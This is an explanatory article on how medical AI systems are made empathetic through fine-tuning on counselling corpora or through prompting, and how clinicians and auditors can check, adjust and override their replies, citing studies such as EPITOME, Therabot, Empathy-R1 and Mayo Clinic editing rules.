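# Fine-tuning or prompting for empathy in medical AI: auditing, adjusting and overriding emotional responses

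## What empathy in medical AI means and where it can be set

Some medical AI systems now draft replies to patients for a doctor or nurse to send, and others talk with patients directly. Both kinds usually run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its replies can be medically correct and still sound cold, and developers have two main ways to change that. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on conversations in which a helper comforts someone in distress. Or they can prompt it, which means giving it written instructions each time it runs, without changing the model itself.

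*Large Language Models and Empathy*, a systematic review by Sorin, Brin and colleagues (2024), links empathy to patients' satisfaction, trust and willingness to stick with treatment. But someone also has to check what a medical AI tells frightened people, adjust its tone when needed, and stop bad replies. How easy this is may depend on whether the empathy comes from fine-tuning or prompting.

### How a language model arrives at a tone

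A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Each step computes

p(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. There are usually billions of them, and no one can read them as instructions. Engineers call the moment when a trained model runs to produce a reply "inference time", and at that moment the weights normally stay fixed. Apart from some chance in how the software picks among likely tokens, the reply depends on the text and the weights. So there are two places to set the tone.

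Fine-tuning on counselling dialogues changes the model's weights, θ, so that the words "I'm so sorry" become more probable after a message from someone in distress. This change carries over into every later conversation. A developer can also raise the probability by adding a line such as "Acknowledge the patient's feelings before giving advice", which changes the text so far but not the weights. The line usually goes in the system prompt, the written instructions that the deployer places before the conversation each time the model runs. If the deployer deletes the line, it no longer affects the next conversation.

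Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, begins every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, according to its documentation page *System prompts*. Updates to this prompt do not apply to the interface through which other companies build on Claude. A hospital or vendor using that interface therefore needs its own instructions if it wants a particular bedside manner.

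A hospital that prompts for empathy still relies on training that someone else did, because a system prompt only works if training has made the model responsive to instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command under which the company's models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and whatever tendency a model has to do so is in its weights. Empathy can also be adjusted through activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state at inference time. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to shift the empathy of replies without retraining the model or adding any empathy instruction to the prompt.

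Where the tone comes from can also affect who is responsible for it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions in the official documents were often ambiguous or inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while a system prompt is part of the system around it.

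Courts have begun to make similar distinctions. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the behaviour. A hospital that writes its own system prompt would seem to be in a similar position to those developers, although one obscenity case offers little guidance for hospitals.

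### What counts as empathy in a text

Psychologists usually split empathy into a cognitive part, understanding what another person feels, and an affective part, feeling something in response. Sorin and colleagues found elements of the cognitive part in the language models of 2023 and noted that such models have no emotional experience. A hospital does not need to settle whether any machine could feel something, because it can check only the words.

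The narrower term "expressed empathy" means empathy as it appears in the text of a reply, with no claim that the system feels anything. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, used the term for human volunteers on support forums. They distinguished it from perceived empathy, which is what the person seeking help senses in the reply, because the two can differ. They measured expressed empathy partly because asking distressed people to rate the replies they receive is difficult and ethically risky.

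Their scoring scheme, EPITOME, divides expressed empathy into three components and scores each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The example sentences below, also theirs, are all replies to someone who has just written that an anxiety attack is coming on.

| Component | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
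| Interpretations | Conveys an understanding of what the person feels | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings the person has not stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice, or only gives facts, scores zero on all three however sound it is.

Even on sites that exist for support, people's replies don't normally score high on every measure. Trained raters applied the scheme to 10,143 exchanges from the peer-support network TalkLife and from Reddit. They found strong interpretations in about 26% of the replies, strong explorations in 15% and strong emotional reactions in only 6%. A reply can easily be strong in one respect and weak in another, such as perceptive but not warm. Ha and colleagues therefore object to a single overall empathy rating, which doesn't show how a reply is empathic.

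EPITOME measures whether a response expresses empathy, and it was built on exchanges between untrained peers, so using it in a clinic requires a separate check of whether the response is true or wise. This limit matters more in medicine than on a forum. For example, EPITOME gives a point to "Everything will be fine," but an oncologist could rarely promise that, and a patient might remember it.

### One patient, two replies

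*RECAP* (Srinivasan, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompting method that makes a model write out its reading of the patient's emotions before it replies. The paper uses an invented patient who makes a good test case. The patient learned last month that they have cancer. Chemotherapy is making them very sick, and they are scared that this will not improve. Their sons keep asking whether they are okay, and they do not know what to say.

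A flat reply might read:

> Nausea is a common side effect of chemotherapy. Your oncology team can adjust your anti-nausea medication. Call them if you cannot keep fluids down for 24 hours, and call immediately if your temperature reaches 38°C. Your treatment centre may have leaflets on talking to family members about cancer.

There is nothing wrong with any of it, and it even deals with the sons. It would score zero on every EPITOME component. An empathetic reply can keep the same medicine:

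> I'm so sorry this month has been so hard. It must be frightening to feel this sick and not know when it will ease, and harder still with your sons asking if you are okay. Your oncology team can adjust your anti-nausea medication, so please tell them how bad it has become. Call them if you cannot keep fluids down for 24 hours, and call immediately if your temperature reaches 38°C. Are you worried that an honest answer would scare your sons?

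The apology is an emotional reaction, "It must be frightening" is an interpretation, and the closing question is an exploration. The right amount and kind of empathy depend on the setting. In a live chat, the patient can answer the question at once, but in a hospital's messaging system it invites another message that somebody has to read.

### Who reads the reply before the patient does

Hospitals have reason to want tools that draft replies to patients, whose messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a JAMA study that Olsen (2026) reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. The patient writes through an online portal, the model produces a draft in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician edits it, discards it or sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025.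 The live pilots ran mainly inside the inbox of Epic, a widely used electronic health record, and often combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with the institution's own customisation. The practice has spread beyond the United States. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined its introduction at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands.

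Here a clinician is supposed to see every reply before it is sent. In the pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and when they did, they nearly always edited them first. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretations took physicians the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were frequent. Both kinds of edit concern content, and a clinician who has just corrected a test result and an appointment may have little patience left for adjusting tone, particularly as raters often judge AI drafts to be at least as empathetic as clinicians' own messages.

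In patient-facing medical chat, the model's answer to a question about symptoms or treatment goes straight to the patient. Software filters may screen it and staff may read the log later, but the patient is normally the first person to see it. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026), a news roundup, reports that the US health research agency ARPA-H chose teams in June 2026 for ADVOCATE, a three-year programme that aims to produce the first autonomous AI agent authorised by the Food and Drug Administration to give heart patients specialty care around the clock. Such an agent could hardly be autonomous if a clinician had to approve each message. Patients may not welcome this. In a survey reported in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026), they were more open to doctors using AI for administrative work than for diagnosis.

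Mental health chatbots also reply directly, usually with no clinician in between. Without empathy, the reply to the chemotherapy patient would still contain useful advice about fever, but a conversation about despair may have little left to offer, because the conversation is most of the care. Sorin and colleagues describe one experiment in which ChatGPT-based chatbots playing psychiatrists repeated general empathetic phrases too often and asked fewer in-depth questions about symptoms than physicians did. In EPITOME's terms, that looks like plenty of emotional reaction and too little exploration, which in psychiatry can mean that symptoms are missed. Those models are three years old, but the failure is still worth knowing about because a quick reader could easily mistake it for warmth.

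### Auditing, adjusting and overriding

Suppose the reply to the chemotherapy patient had included the sentence "You'll be feeling better soon", and the patient doesn't feel better and complains. The hospital now has three different jobs, which people tend to talk about as one.

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks what the system does, why it does it, and which version did it. For this complaint, an auditor would want the exact reply, the system prompt and weights in use that day, and any intermediate steps the model wrote. They would also want to know how many other patients received the same promise.

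Adjustment means changing the system so that its future replies differ. For example, the hospital might want it never to predict recovery for anyone in treatment. Rewriting the prompt or retraining the model could achieve this. Whoever makes the change should then test that the system has stopped predicting recovery and that its other behavior hasn't changed.

An override is a clinician's power to edit, replace, block or stop a response in a particular case, or to change the emotional reading behind it, for example by telling the system that the patient is more frightened than hopeful. When the system drafts a message for a clinician, overriding can be as simple as deleting a sentence. In direct chat no clinician is present, so an override is possible only if someone built a way to interrupt the conversation and hand it to a person.

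Auditing, adjusting and overriding can each exist without the others. A nurse can delete a promise from a reply without knowing what produced it. A vendor can train the model to stop making such promises without explaining why it made them, and an auditor may trace them to a single line of the prompt but have no authority to change it. Srinivasan and colleagues group these abilities together when they write that fine-tuned empathy is less transparent and harder to audit or adjust in each dialogue, and that RECAP's visible emotion ratings let healthcare providers understand and potentially override the system's decisions. These claims need separate evidence, since showing that a clinician can read the ratings would not show that changing a rating changes the reply.

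### Transparent to whom?

"Transparent" also needs to be defined separately for clinicians, auditors and patients. A clinician with a full inbox has only seconds, so a short note beside the draft on what the system took the patient to be feeling is more useful than a full log. An auditor working weeks later needs stored records with version numbers, including that note. The patient needs to know whether software wrote the message and whether a person read it before it was sent.

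Writing instructions in plain text does not guarantee that any of these people can see them. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats. A vendor could likewise withhold its empathy instructions from the hospital that pays for them, leaving the hospital no more able to read the prompt than the weights.

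Srinivasan and colleagues make an argument for RECAP that needs testing. They claim that empathy trained into a model is opaque because no one can read the model's weights as instructions, while prompted empathy can be inspected and corrected because the instructions and the model's intermediate steps are in words.

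## Training empathy into a model with counselling data

Developers who want to train empathy into a model usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They train an existing model on thousands of messages from people in distress, each paired with a reply they consider good, adjusting its weights until it tends to produce similar replies. A collection of such dialogues, real or invented, is called a counselling corpus. Anyone with access to the corpus can read it, unlike the model's weights. The model will copy poor replies in the corpus as readily as kind ones, so the choice of corpus probably matters more than any technical setting.

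### Therabot's false starts

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began building at Dartmouth in 2019. They first trained it on exchanges from peer-support websites, where people with serious illnesses consoled one another. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), they hoped it would learn supportive, empowering language. It also learned to express despair, and The Daily Beast's *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot* reports that this version wrote "I want my life to be over". This was consistent with its training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model continue a conversation as the people in the corpus would, and on those forums the person answering could be as unwell as the person asking.

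The team then trained the model on transcripts of professional psychotherapy. In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, Jacobson describes telling the new version that he felt depressed and asking what he should do. It replied "mm hmm". Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their mother or their parents. A therapist's "mm hmm" can keep a patient talking when they are in the same room, but it is useless as a reply on a screen.

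The Therabot team wrote its own training data. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes an original training set that follows current best practice in psychotherapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the work on Therabot had taken more than 100 people and 100,000 hours over six years. Writing the data also let the team decide how the chatbot should behave in difficult moments. For example, if a user says they love it, it should ask what makes them feel that way and not declare love in return.

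Jacobson told Hepburn that the team reuses the same data when it moves to a newer base model, which keeps the chatbot's behaviour fairly similar. The versions in the clinical trial started from Falcon and Llama 2, two models whose weights anyone can download. Valley News (2026) reports that the team trained its own model from scratch, but given Jacobson's account, they presumably built the data from scratch, not the model. A hospital buying a similar product should ask whether the model itself was trained from scratch, because one built on Llama 2 keeps much of what Meta trained into it.

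In the trial, symptoms among users with depression fell by an average of 51% after eight weeks, Dartmouth reports. The comparison group was on a waiting list rather than using a prompted chatbot, and researchers monitored every message. The result therefore can't show that expert-written data works better than a good prompt, though Jacobson believes it does. In 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

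### Choosing a corpus

Few teams have 100,000 hours to spend, so most use an existing corpus or generate one. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) and *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) each compare several of the main corpora and introduce a new one.

| Corpus | Where the words come from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Crowdworkers chatting about emotional situations | About 25,000 conversations |
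| ESConv | Pairs of people playing help-seeker and supporter | 1,300 conversations |
| Psych8k | Real counselling sessions, which GPT-4 rewrote | 8,187 questions and answers |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o, working from crowdsourced client profiles | 31,577 sessions |
| SQPsychConv | Pairs of open models, working from real patients' questionnaires | 2,090 sessions per generating model |
| Graph2Counsel | GPT-4o, working from maps of six real patients' difficulties | 760 sessions |
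| HealthCareMagic rewrites | Online doctors' answers, which language models softened | About 100,000 exchanges |

EmpatheticDialogues (2019) and ESConv (2021) are mostly of historical interest as training data, although researchers still test on ESConv. They contain conversations between people who were trying to be kind but had no particular clinical skill. Confidentiality makes nearly all real counselling data unavailable, though it would seem better suited to training. Even Psych8k, which Vu and colleagues use as their real-world baseline, was processed with GPT-4, and it consists of single questions and answers, so it has no examples of a counsellor following up.

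The remaining options are to rewrite existing conversations or invent new ones. SoulChat, a Chinese model from 2023, was trained on rewritten, empathetic multi-turn conversations. Newer projects try to base invented dialogues on real patients. Vu and colleagues started with depression and anxiety questionnaires from 2,090 people in two German cities, with and without depression. They turned the scores into plain English and gave the result to two language models, one playing the therapist and the other the client. The models alternated for at least 15 turns, until the therapist model signalled the end of the session.

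Mandal and colleagues began with 76 therapy transcripts from six patients at a clinic in Ohio. For each transcript they used a graph of how the patient's difficulties feed one another, such as fear of judgment leading to overthinking. The graphs contain no biography, so the researchers could invent several clients from each one. For example, they gave trouble adapting to new responsibilities to both a 37-year-old chef in an unfamiliar restaurant and a widowed father of 50. Four clinicians ranked sessions from the resulting corpus, Graph2Counsel, against those from three other synthetic corpora. Graph2Counsel had the best average rank for authenticity, 1.43 against 2.22 for CACTUS, and the clinicians marked 0.5% of its sessions as unsafe, against 3% for CACTUS. However, the corpus is based on only six people with anxiety and depression at one clinic, none of whom was there to discuss medical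 treatment such as chemotherapy.

Most of these corpora also contain only one session per client. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used published case reports to generate about six connected sessions for each of 1,400 clients. Two psychology experts rated the empathy of these sessions at 4.82 out of 5, against 4.59 for CACTUS.

For a hospital, the most relevant training data is medical conversations. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (Tsai and Chen, 2025) started with about 100,000 exchanges from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors tend to answer briefly and flatly. In a little over half of them, a language model rewrote just the doctor's answer to make it more compassionate. In the rest, GPT-4o mini also rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment,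 frustration or distrust, and then rewrote the answer to soothe that emotion. Its prompt included an instruction to keep the original information. Someone medically qualified should check that it did, since a model fine-tuned on these answers would be trained to reproduce any mistakes in them.

### Cleaning the data and checking consent

Routine cleaning removes whatever doesn't belong in the data. In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 40,959 questions and 168,470 answers from Chinese counselling platforms and social media. They removed advertisements, questions unrelated to psychology and answers of 100 characters or fewer, and anonymised the rest.

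Consent is harder, because the people who wrote those posts wanted help from readers, and publishing a post is not obviously consent to training a model on it. Mandal and colleagues had an ethics board's approval and the patients' informed consent, and clinical experts checked every graph for anything that might identify someone. Vu and colleagues used data without names, but the terms of access still barred them from sending it to outside companies such as OpenAI, so they ran open models on their own machines. A hospital that wants to train on its own portal messages would face similar restrictions. Deleting names would not be enough, because someone could identify a patient from the combination of a rare disease and a small town.

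Whoever cleans the data should also look for sentences that would be false if software said them. "I went through the same thing" is comforting on a forum, and "Let's look at that ear on Tuesday" is normal from a doctor, but a model that learns either will eventually say it to a patient. If the team records what it removed and why, an auditor who later finds odd behaviour in the model can start by checking that record.

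### From dialogue to training example

Each training example pairs an input with a target reply. For the chemotherapy patient, the input would be the deployer's instructions followed by the patient's message about nausea and worried sons, and the target would be the warmer of the two replies. A longer conversation yields one example for each of the helper's turns, with everything said before that turn as the input.

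Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, on dialogues adapted from *In Treatment*, a television drama about a therapist. Each example contains the type of problem, the patient's words, the patient's emotion, the therapist's reply and the therapist's emotion, in that order and separated by markers. Zhang and Ive masked everything before the reply, so the training software shows those words to the model but doesn't score its predictions of them. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write the patient's half of the conversation.

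The dialogues were split into 815 for training, 102 for checking progress and 102 for the final test. If a team has several conversations with the same patient, all of them should go in the same set. Otherwise the test partly measures how much the model has memorised about that patient.

### What training does to the weights

SFT changes the weights so as to reduce a single number, the loss. In slightly simplified notation, Tsai and Chen define it as

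L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | Xᵢ, yᵢ,₍<ₜ₎; θ)

- θ stands for the weights, the only thing that training can change.
- i counts the training examples, from 1 to N.
- Xᵢ is the input of example i, meaning the instructions and the patient's message.
- t counts the tokens of the target reply, from 1 to Tᵢ, the length of that reply.
- yᵢ,ₜ is the token at position t of the target reply, and yᵢ,₍<ₜ₎ is all the tokens before it.
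- P is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. If the target reply begins "I'm so sorry" and the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.05 after "I'm so", that token adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.5. For each small batch of examples, the software calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly.

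The formula has no term for empathy or truth. Zhang and Ive point out that SFT doesn't properly distinguish critical errors from small variations in wording. It can penalise a wrong digit in a dose about as much as writing "worried" where the target has "anxious".

### Training an adapter instead of the whole model

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and computing time. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, a survey by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes an alternative that needs less of both: freezing most of the model and training a small added part. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and the added part is called an adapter.

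Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights called matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

output = Wx + s · B(Ax)

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 32, the matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 32, and the matrix B expands those 32 back to 4,096. The number s scales the correction. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 values, about 1.6% as many as W has.

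LoRA works if the change from a flat tone to a warm one is simple enough to fit through that bottleneck of 32 numbers, and it often seems to be. Mandal and colleagues used a variant called QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights less precisely to save memory. Because the adapter can be kept in its own file, a hospital may later be able to weaken or remove it. The adapter is no easier to interpret than the model's other weights, though, and nobody can tell by reading its 262,144 numbers which ones make the model apologise.

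### Picking a checkpoint

During training, the software saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The team usually picks the one with the lowest loss on dialogues held out from training. That loss falls at first, then rises once the model starts memorising its training examples. When the corpus contains real patients' words, memorising is also a privacy problem, because the model might repeat them.

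There is no standard amount of training. Tsai and Chen went through their data once, and Vu and colleagues went through theirs five times. The lowest loss only identifies the checkpoint that best predicts the corpus, so a hospital would do better to run several checkpoints on the same patient messages, including some emergencies, and have clinicians compare the replies without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

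### What the trained models gained and lost

Tsai and Chen fine-tuned a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 and compared it with the same model prompted to be empathetic. A second language model scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were. The original model averaged 0.54. Prompting raised that to 0.64, and SFT on the emotional questions and soothing replies also reached 0.64. Only direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, did clearly better, at 0.67. Tsai and Chen write that the fine-tuned models consistently beat prompting, but in their results this SFT version ties with prompting and three other fine-tuned versions score slightly lower, at 0.63.

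The paper also reports gains in medical knowledge, which it measures by how many words the reply shares with the real doctor's answer. On the simplest of these measures, SFT scored 27.3 and prompting scored 12.3. Word overlap is a poor test of knowledge. One SFT reply tells a frightened patient that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV", yet using the word "HIV" would still raise its score.

Vu and colleagues used a better test of knowledge and found that training on counselling data lowered the model's score. They tested Llama 3 8B on CounselingBench, a set of about 1,600 multiple-choice questions from mock exams for counsellors. Without any training on counselling, the model scored 0.54 out of 1. The seven versions fine-tuned on their synthetic sessions scored between 0.42 and 0.51, the one trained on Psych8k scored 0.47, and the one trained on CACTUS scored 0.35. But therapists who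 compared replies without knowing which model wrote them preferred one of the models trained on the synthetic sessions to the original Llama and to the models trained on Psych8k and CACTUS.

Vu and colleagues argue that multiple-choice exams are a bad measure of counselling, and they may be right. The training may also have improved the model's manner but made it lose some knowledge. A hospital should take this second possibility seriously, because patients ask questions that have right answers and researchers at Oxford have separately found that training models to sound warmer made them less accurate.

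Mandal and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each of four synthetic corpora and had GPT-4o grade the replies. The model trained on Graph2Counsel scored 4.26 out of 5 for empathy, and the other three scored between 3.94 and 4.09. The main comparisons leave out the untrained model, so they help with choosing a corpus but provide little evidence on whether to train at all.

### Empathy-R1: training a model to reason before it replies

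A fine-tuned model, like a prompted one, can show its reasoning. Yao and colleagues trained Empathy-R1 to write out its reasoning before each answer in four layers: the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the reply, and a strategy for responding.

Training had two stages. For the SFT stage, the team took questions that already had good human answers and used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to write the four layers connecting each question to its answer. A psychology professional vetted the results, which left 200 examples. After this stage alone, the base model, Qwen3-8B, scored worse than before on every automatic measure, which the researchers attribute to the rigid format.

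The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote four replies to each question, and training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. A reply got one point for having all four layers and an answer in the right format, and another if a separately trained scoring model rated the answer close enough in meaning to the question.

Twenty members of the public then ranked the answers of six models to 100 questions. They ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time and the next best, the untrained Qwen model, 16.3% of the time. That is about 2.7 times as often, although the paper's conclusion says nearly four times. On questions from an older collection, Empathy-R1 had a smaller lead, with 37.5% to DeepSeek-R1's 28%. The written reasoning may not account for most of the improvement. A version trained without it still scored 0.296 for word overlap with human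 answers, compared with 0.314 for the full version and 0.253 for the original model.

Yao and colleagues call the reasoning transparent and interpretable, and a clinician can read it. But the model learned from examples to write reasons for an answer that someone else had already given. The rewards depended only on whether the four layers were present, not on whether they were right or whether the answer followed from them, so a model could misread the patient completely in the first layer and still receive both points.

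### Stock phrases, borrowed habits and bad medicine

The most visible failure is the repetition of stock phrases. Tsai and Chen print six replies from their trained models to two very different patients. All six begin with "I understand", and four end by telling the patient not to hesitate to reach out. This happens because a model reduces its loss by matching how often words appear in its training data. If half the replies in a corpus open with the same words, the model learns to give those words about half the probability, and software that favours the most likely token then chooses them nearly every time. "I understand how you feel" is also EPITOME's example of a weak interpretation, so the model has learned to express the same mild empathy to everyone.

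Other habits are harder to spot in a single reply. In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) found that 67.4% of the counsellor's turns in one Chinese synthetic corpus end in a question mark, and 43.9% in another. The invented clients explain everything at the start and are unusually keen to cooperate. Sessions are also short, averaging about 6 to 18 exchanges in the four synthetic corpora Qi and Inaba measured, compared with 35 or more in conversations with human counsellors. Training on these conversations gives a model few examples of patients who give one-word answers.

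Qi and Inaba used the patterns of human counselling sessions to lengthen short synthetic dialogues. Psychology students preferred the longer versions more than 70% of the time. However, the longer versions won 28% and lost 46% of comparisons with dialogues from professional textbooks.

A corpus can also make a model too detached. Zhang and Ive trained their model on a television therapist who is mostly neutral, and it became neutral too. When a user wrote that they couldn't stop thinking about their dead grandmother, it answered, "And you wanna tell me what you wanna do for her?" The paper reports 99.34% accuracy at producing the right therapist emotion, but this is less impressive because the right emotion is usually neutral. A model that graded the replies gave them an average of 1.7 out of 5. GPT-2 is far weaker than anything a hospital would buy today, but training would also push a stronger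 model to copy the tone of its data.

Hu and colleagues warn more generally that SFT can make a model less flexible, amplify the biases in its data and worsen its performance in situations the data didn't cover. Counselling data leaves out many medical situations. In the benchmark that Mandal and colleagues used, giving medical advice counts as a fault, and their best model did it in only 4% of replies. Avoiding medical advice is sensible for a counsellor, but the chemotherapy patient needs to be told to call if their temperature reaches 38°C.

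Medical dialogues cause a separate problem because the doctors who wrote them could do things that software can't. The patient worried about HIV had tested negative several times over three months. Tsai and Chen's DPO model, which scored highest for comfort, generated a reply that expressed pride in them and promised to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce their risk. The model can't prescribe anything, and drugs that prevent HIV after exposure have to be started within about three days.

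## Controlling empathy with prompts and staged reasoning

A hospital that rents access to a model may be unable to retrain it, but it can always give the model instructions. These range from a few words about tone to a chain of separate requests, each of which has the model produce intermediate text before the patient gets a reply. A deployer can try new instructions in an afternoon, but a small change in wording can have unintended effects.

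### A few words about tone

The simplest method is to tell the model what tone to use. In *Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes*, Bowden, Moreno and colleagues (2026) invented 20 paediatric cases and had ChatGPT write two clinical notes for each, using instructions that differed only in a brief phrase specifying a neutral or an empathetic tone. Two raters, who did not know which phrase had produced each note, scored the notes on the CARE measure, a questionnaire designed for patients to rate their doctor's empathy. They gave the empathetic notes 3.8 out of 5 and the neutral ones 2.6. The empathetic notes also contained more empathic statements, 3.9 per note compared with 1.3.

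The added empathy was mostly generic, with little specific to the child. More seriously, a note about a patient with Crohn's disease records that the patient's concerns "were acknowledged, and reassurance was provided", although the case was invented and the model had no account of a consultation to work from. In a real medical record, that sentence would be a false statement about what the clinician did, so a tone instruction is riskier in notes than in messages.

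A prompt's name can be a poor guide to its contents. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compares a "base prompt" with an "empathy prompt" on 50 questions from US government health websites and 50 from an online consultation service. The paper describes the empathy prompt as an instruction to respond with more emotional awareness, but the text in its appendix never mentions empathy or emotion. It tells the model to use short sentences, common words and little jargon. The base prompt requires a formal, scientific tone in the third person, so the study compares plain language with deliberately formal language.

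Plain language still helped a lot. The reading level of GPT-5's answers to the government questions fell from about grade 17 to grade 10, and patients' ratings of the answers' emotional tone rose from 2.3 to 3.8 out of 5. Some of the coldness patients perceive may come from prose that is hard to read.

Experts' accuracy ratings, however, fell on the questions from the consultation service for all four models that received the empathy prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 5.0 to 1.5, while patients' trust in its answers rose slightly, from 4.65 to 4.75. The standard deviations suggest that there were only two expert raters, so the size of the drop means little, but if the answers did get worse, the patients' trust ratings didn't reflect it.

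### Personas and longer instructions

A persona gives the model a role. Srinivasan and colleagues used the persona "an empathetic, supportive clinician" as one of the methods they compared with RECAP. A role brings in many habits at once, which is convenient, but the deployer can't choose which ones. A model playing a clinician might also write as if it could examine the patient.

In their test, oncology doctors rated replies written with the persona no higher than replies written without it. This is weaker evidence against the persona than it seems, because the instructions that all the methods shared already described the model as an "empathetic, wise oncology assistant", so the persona only added a second kindly role.

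A prompt can specify the features a reply should have. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlikely Storyteller*, took 1,000 real consultations from a Chinese medical website and had OpenAI's o3-mini answer each patient twice, once without special instructions and once with a short prompt that called for storytelling, empathy, personalisation and clarity. A language model labelled the features of every reply, including the original doctors' replies, and a human expert checked and corrected the labels.

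| Feature | Doctors | Model without prompt | Model with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive statements per reply | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Metaphors and small stories per reply | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.67 |
| Replies linking the patient's emotion to their situation | 2.6% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Replies considering the patient's preferences | 15.0% | 20.6% | 54.2% |

These effects are large for one paragraph of instructions, but they are only counts of features in the text, and no patient judged whether the replies were better. Nearly four metaphors is a lot in an answer to a simple question, such as whether to take a tablet with food. The doctors rarely used metaphors, and tended to save them for patients who were very anxious or had already asked several times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the next step is to teach the model when to hold back.

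### Worked examples in the prompt

A deployer can also show the model examples of good replies. Before the chemotherapy patient's message, the prompt could include two or three other patients' messages, each with a reply that the hospital's nurses considered good. The examples become part of the text that the model continues, so it tends to reply in the same manner. This is a little like fine-tuning on a tiny corpus, except that the deployer can delete any example that causes problems.

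Examples can convey distinctions that are tedious to describe. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, needed a model to extract the medical facts from physicians' messages and leave out the comfort, so they put two worked examples in the prompt. In one, the physician reports pneumonia in the right lung and tells the patient they are in good hands. The extracted list of facts includes the pneumonia but omits the reassurance.

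When the aim is empathy, the main risk of giving the model example replies is that it will copy them too closely. If all three examples open with an apology, its reply probably will too, even to someone asking how to book a blood test. Real patients' messages are also awkward to use as examples, because the software sends them to the model with every request. Bowden and colleagues, Barone and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues tested instructions rather than example replies, so their results don't show how much examples would add.

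### Editing a physician's own words

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the Mayo Clinic, argue that a physician should write the reply, however terse, and the model should only make it warmer. They studied 163 messages from patients after prostate cancer surgery, along with the physicians' replies. They estimated that 91% of the questions needed information from the patient's record, which the physician has and a chatbot may not.

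Their first prompt told Llama 3.1 to make the reply more empathetic while preserving its meaning and style. Even so, two urologists who reviewed the 163 edits flagged 32 of them, about one in five, for possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. In 13 of these, the model had recommended follow-up that the physician hadn't. In the others, it speculated about the patient's condition, got a fact wrong, gave unrequested advice, or added false reassurance or needless alarm.

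So they added rules:

- The model must not introduce medical facts, assumptions or diagnoses that the physician did not state.
- It must not add follow-up recommendations, advice, warnings or treatment instructions.
- It must not add false reassurance or unnecessary fear.
- It should keep roughly the same length and change only what is needed to make the tone warmer.
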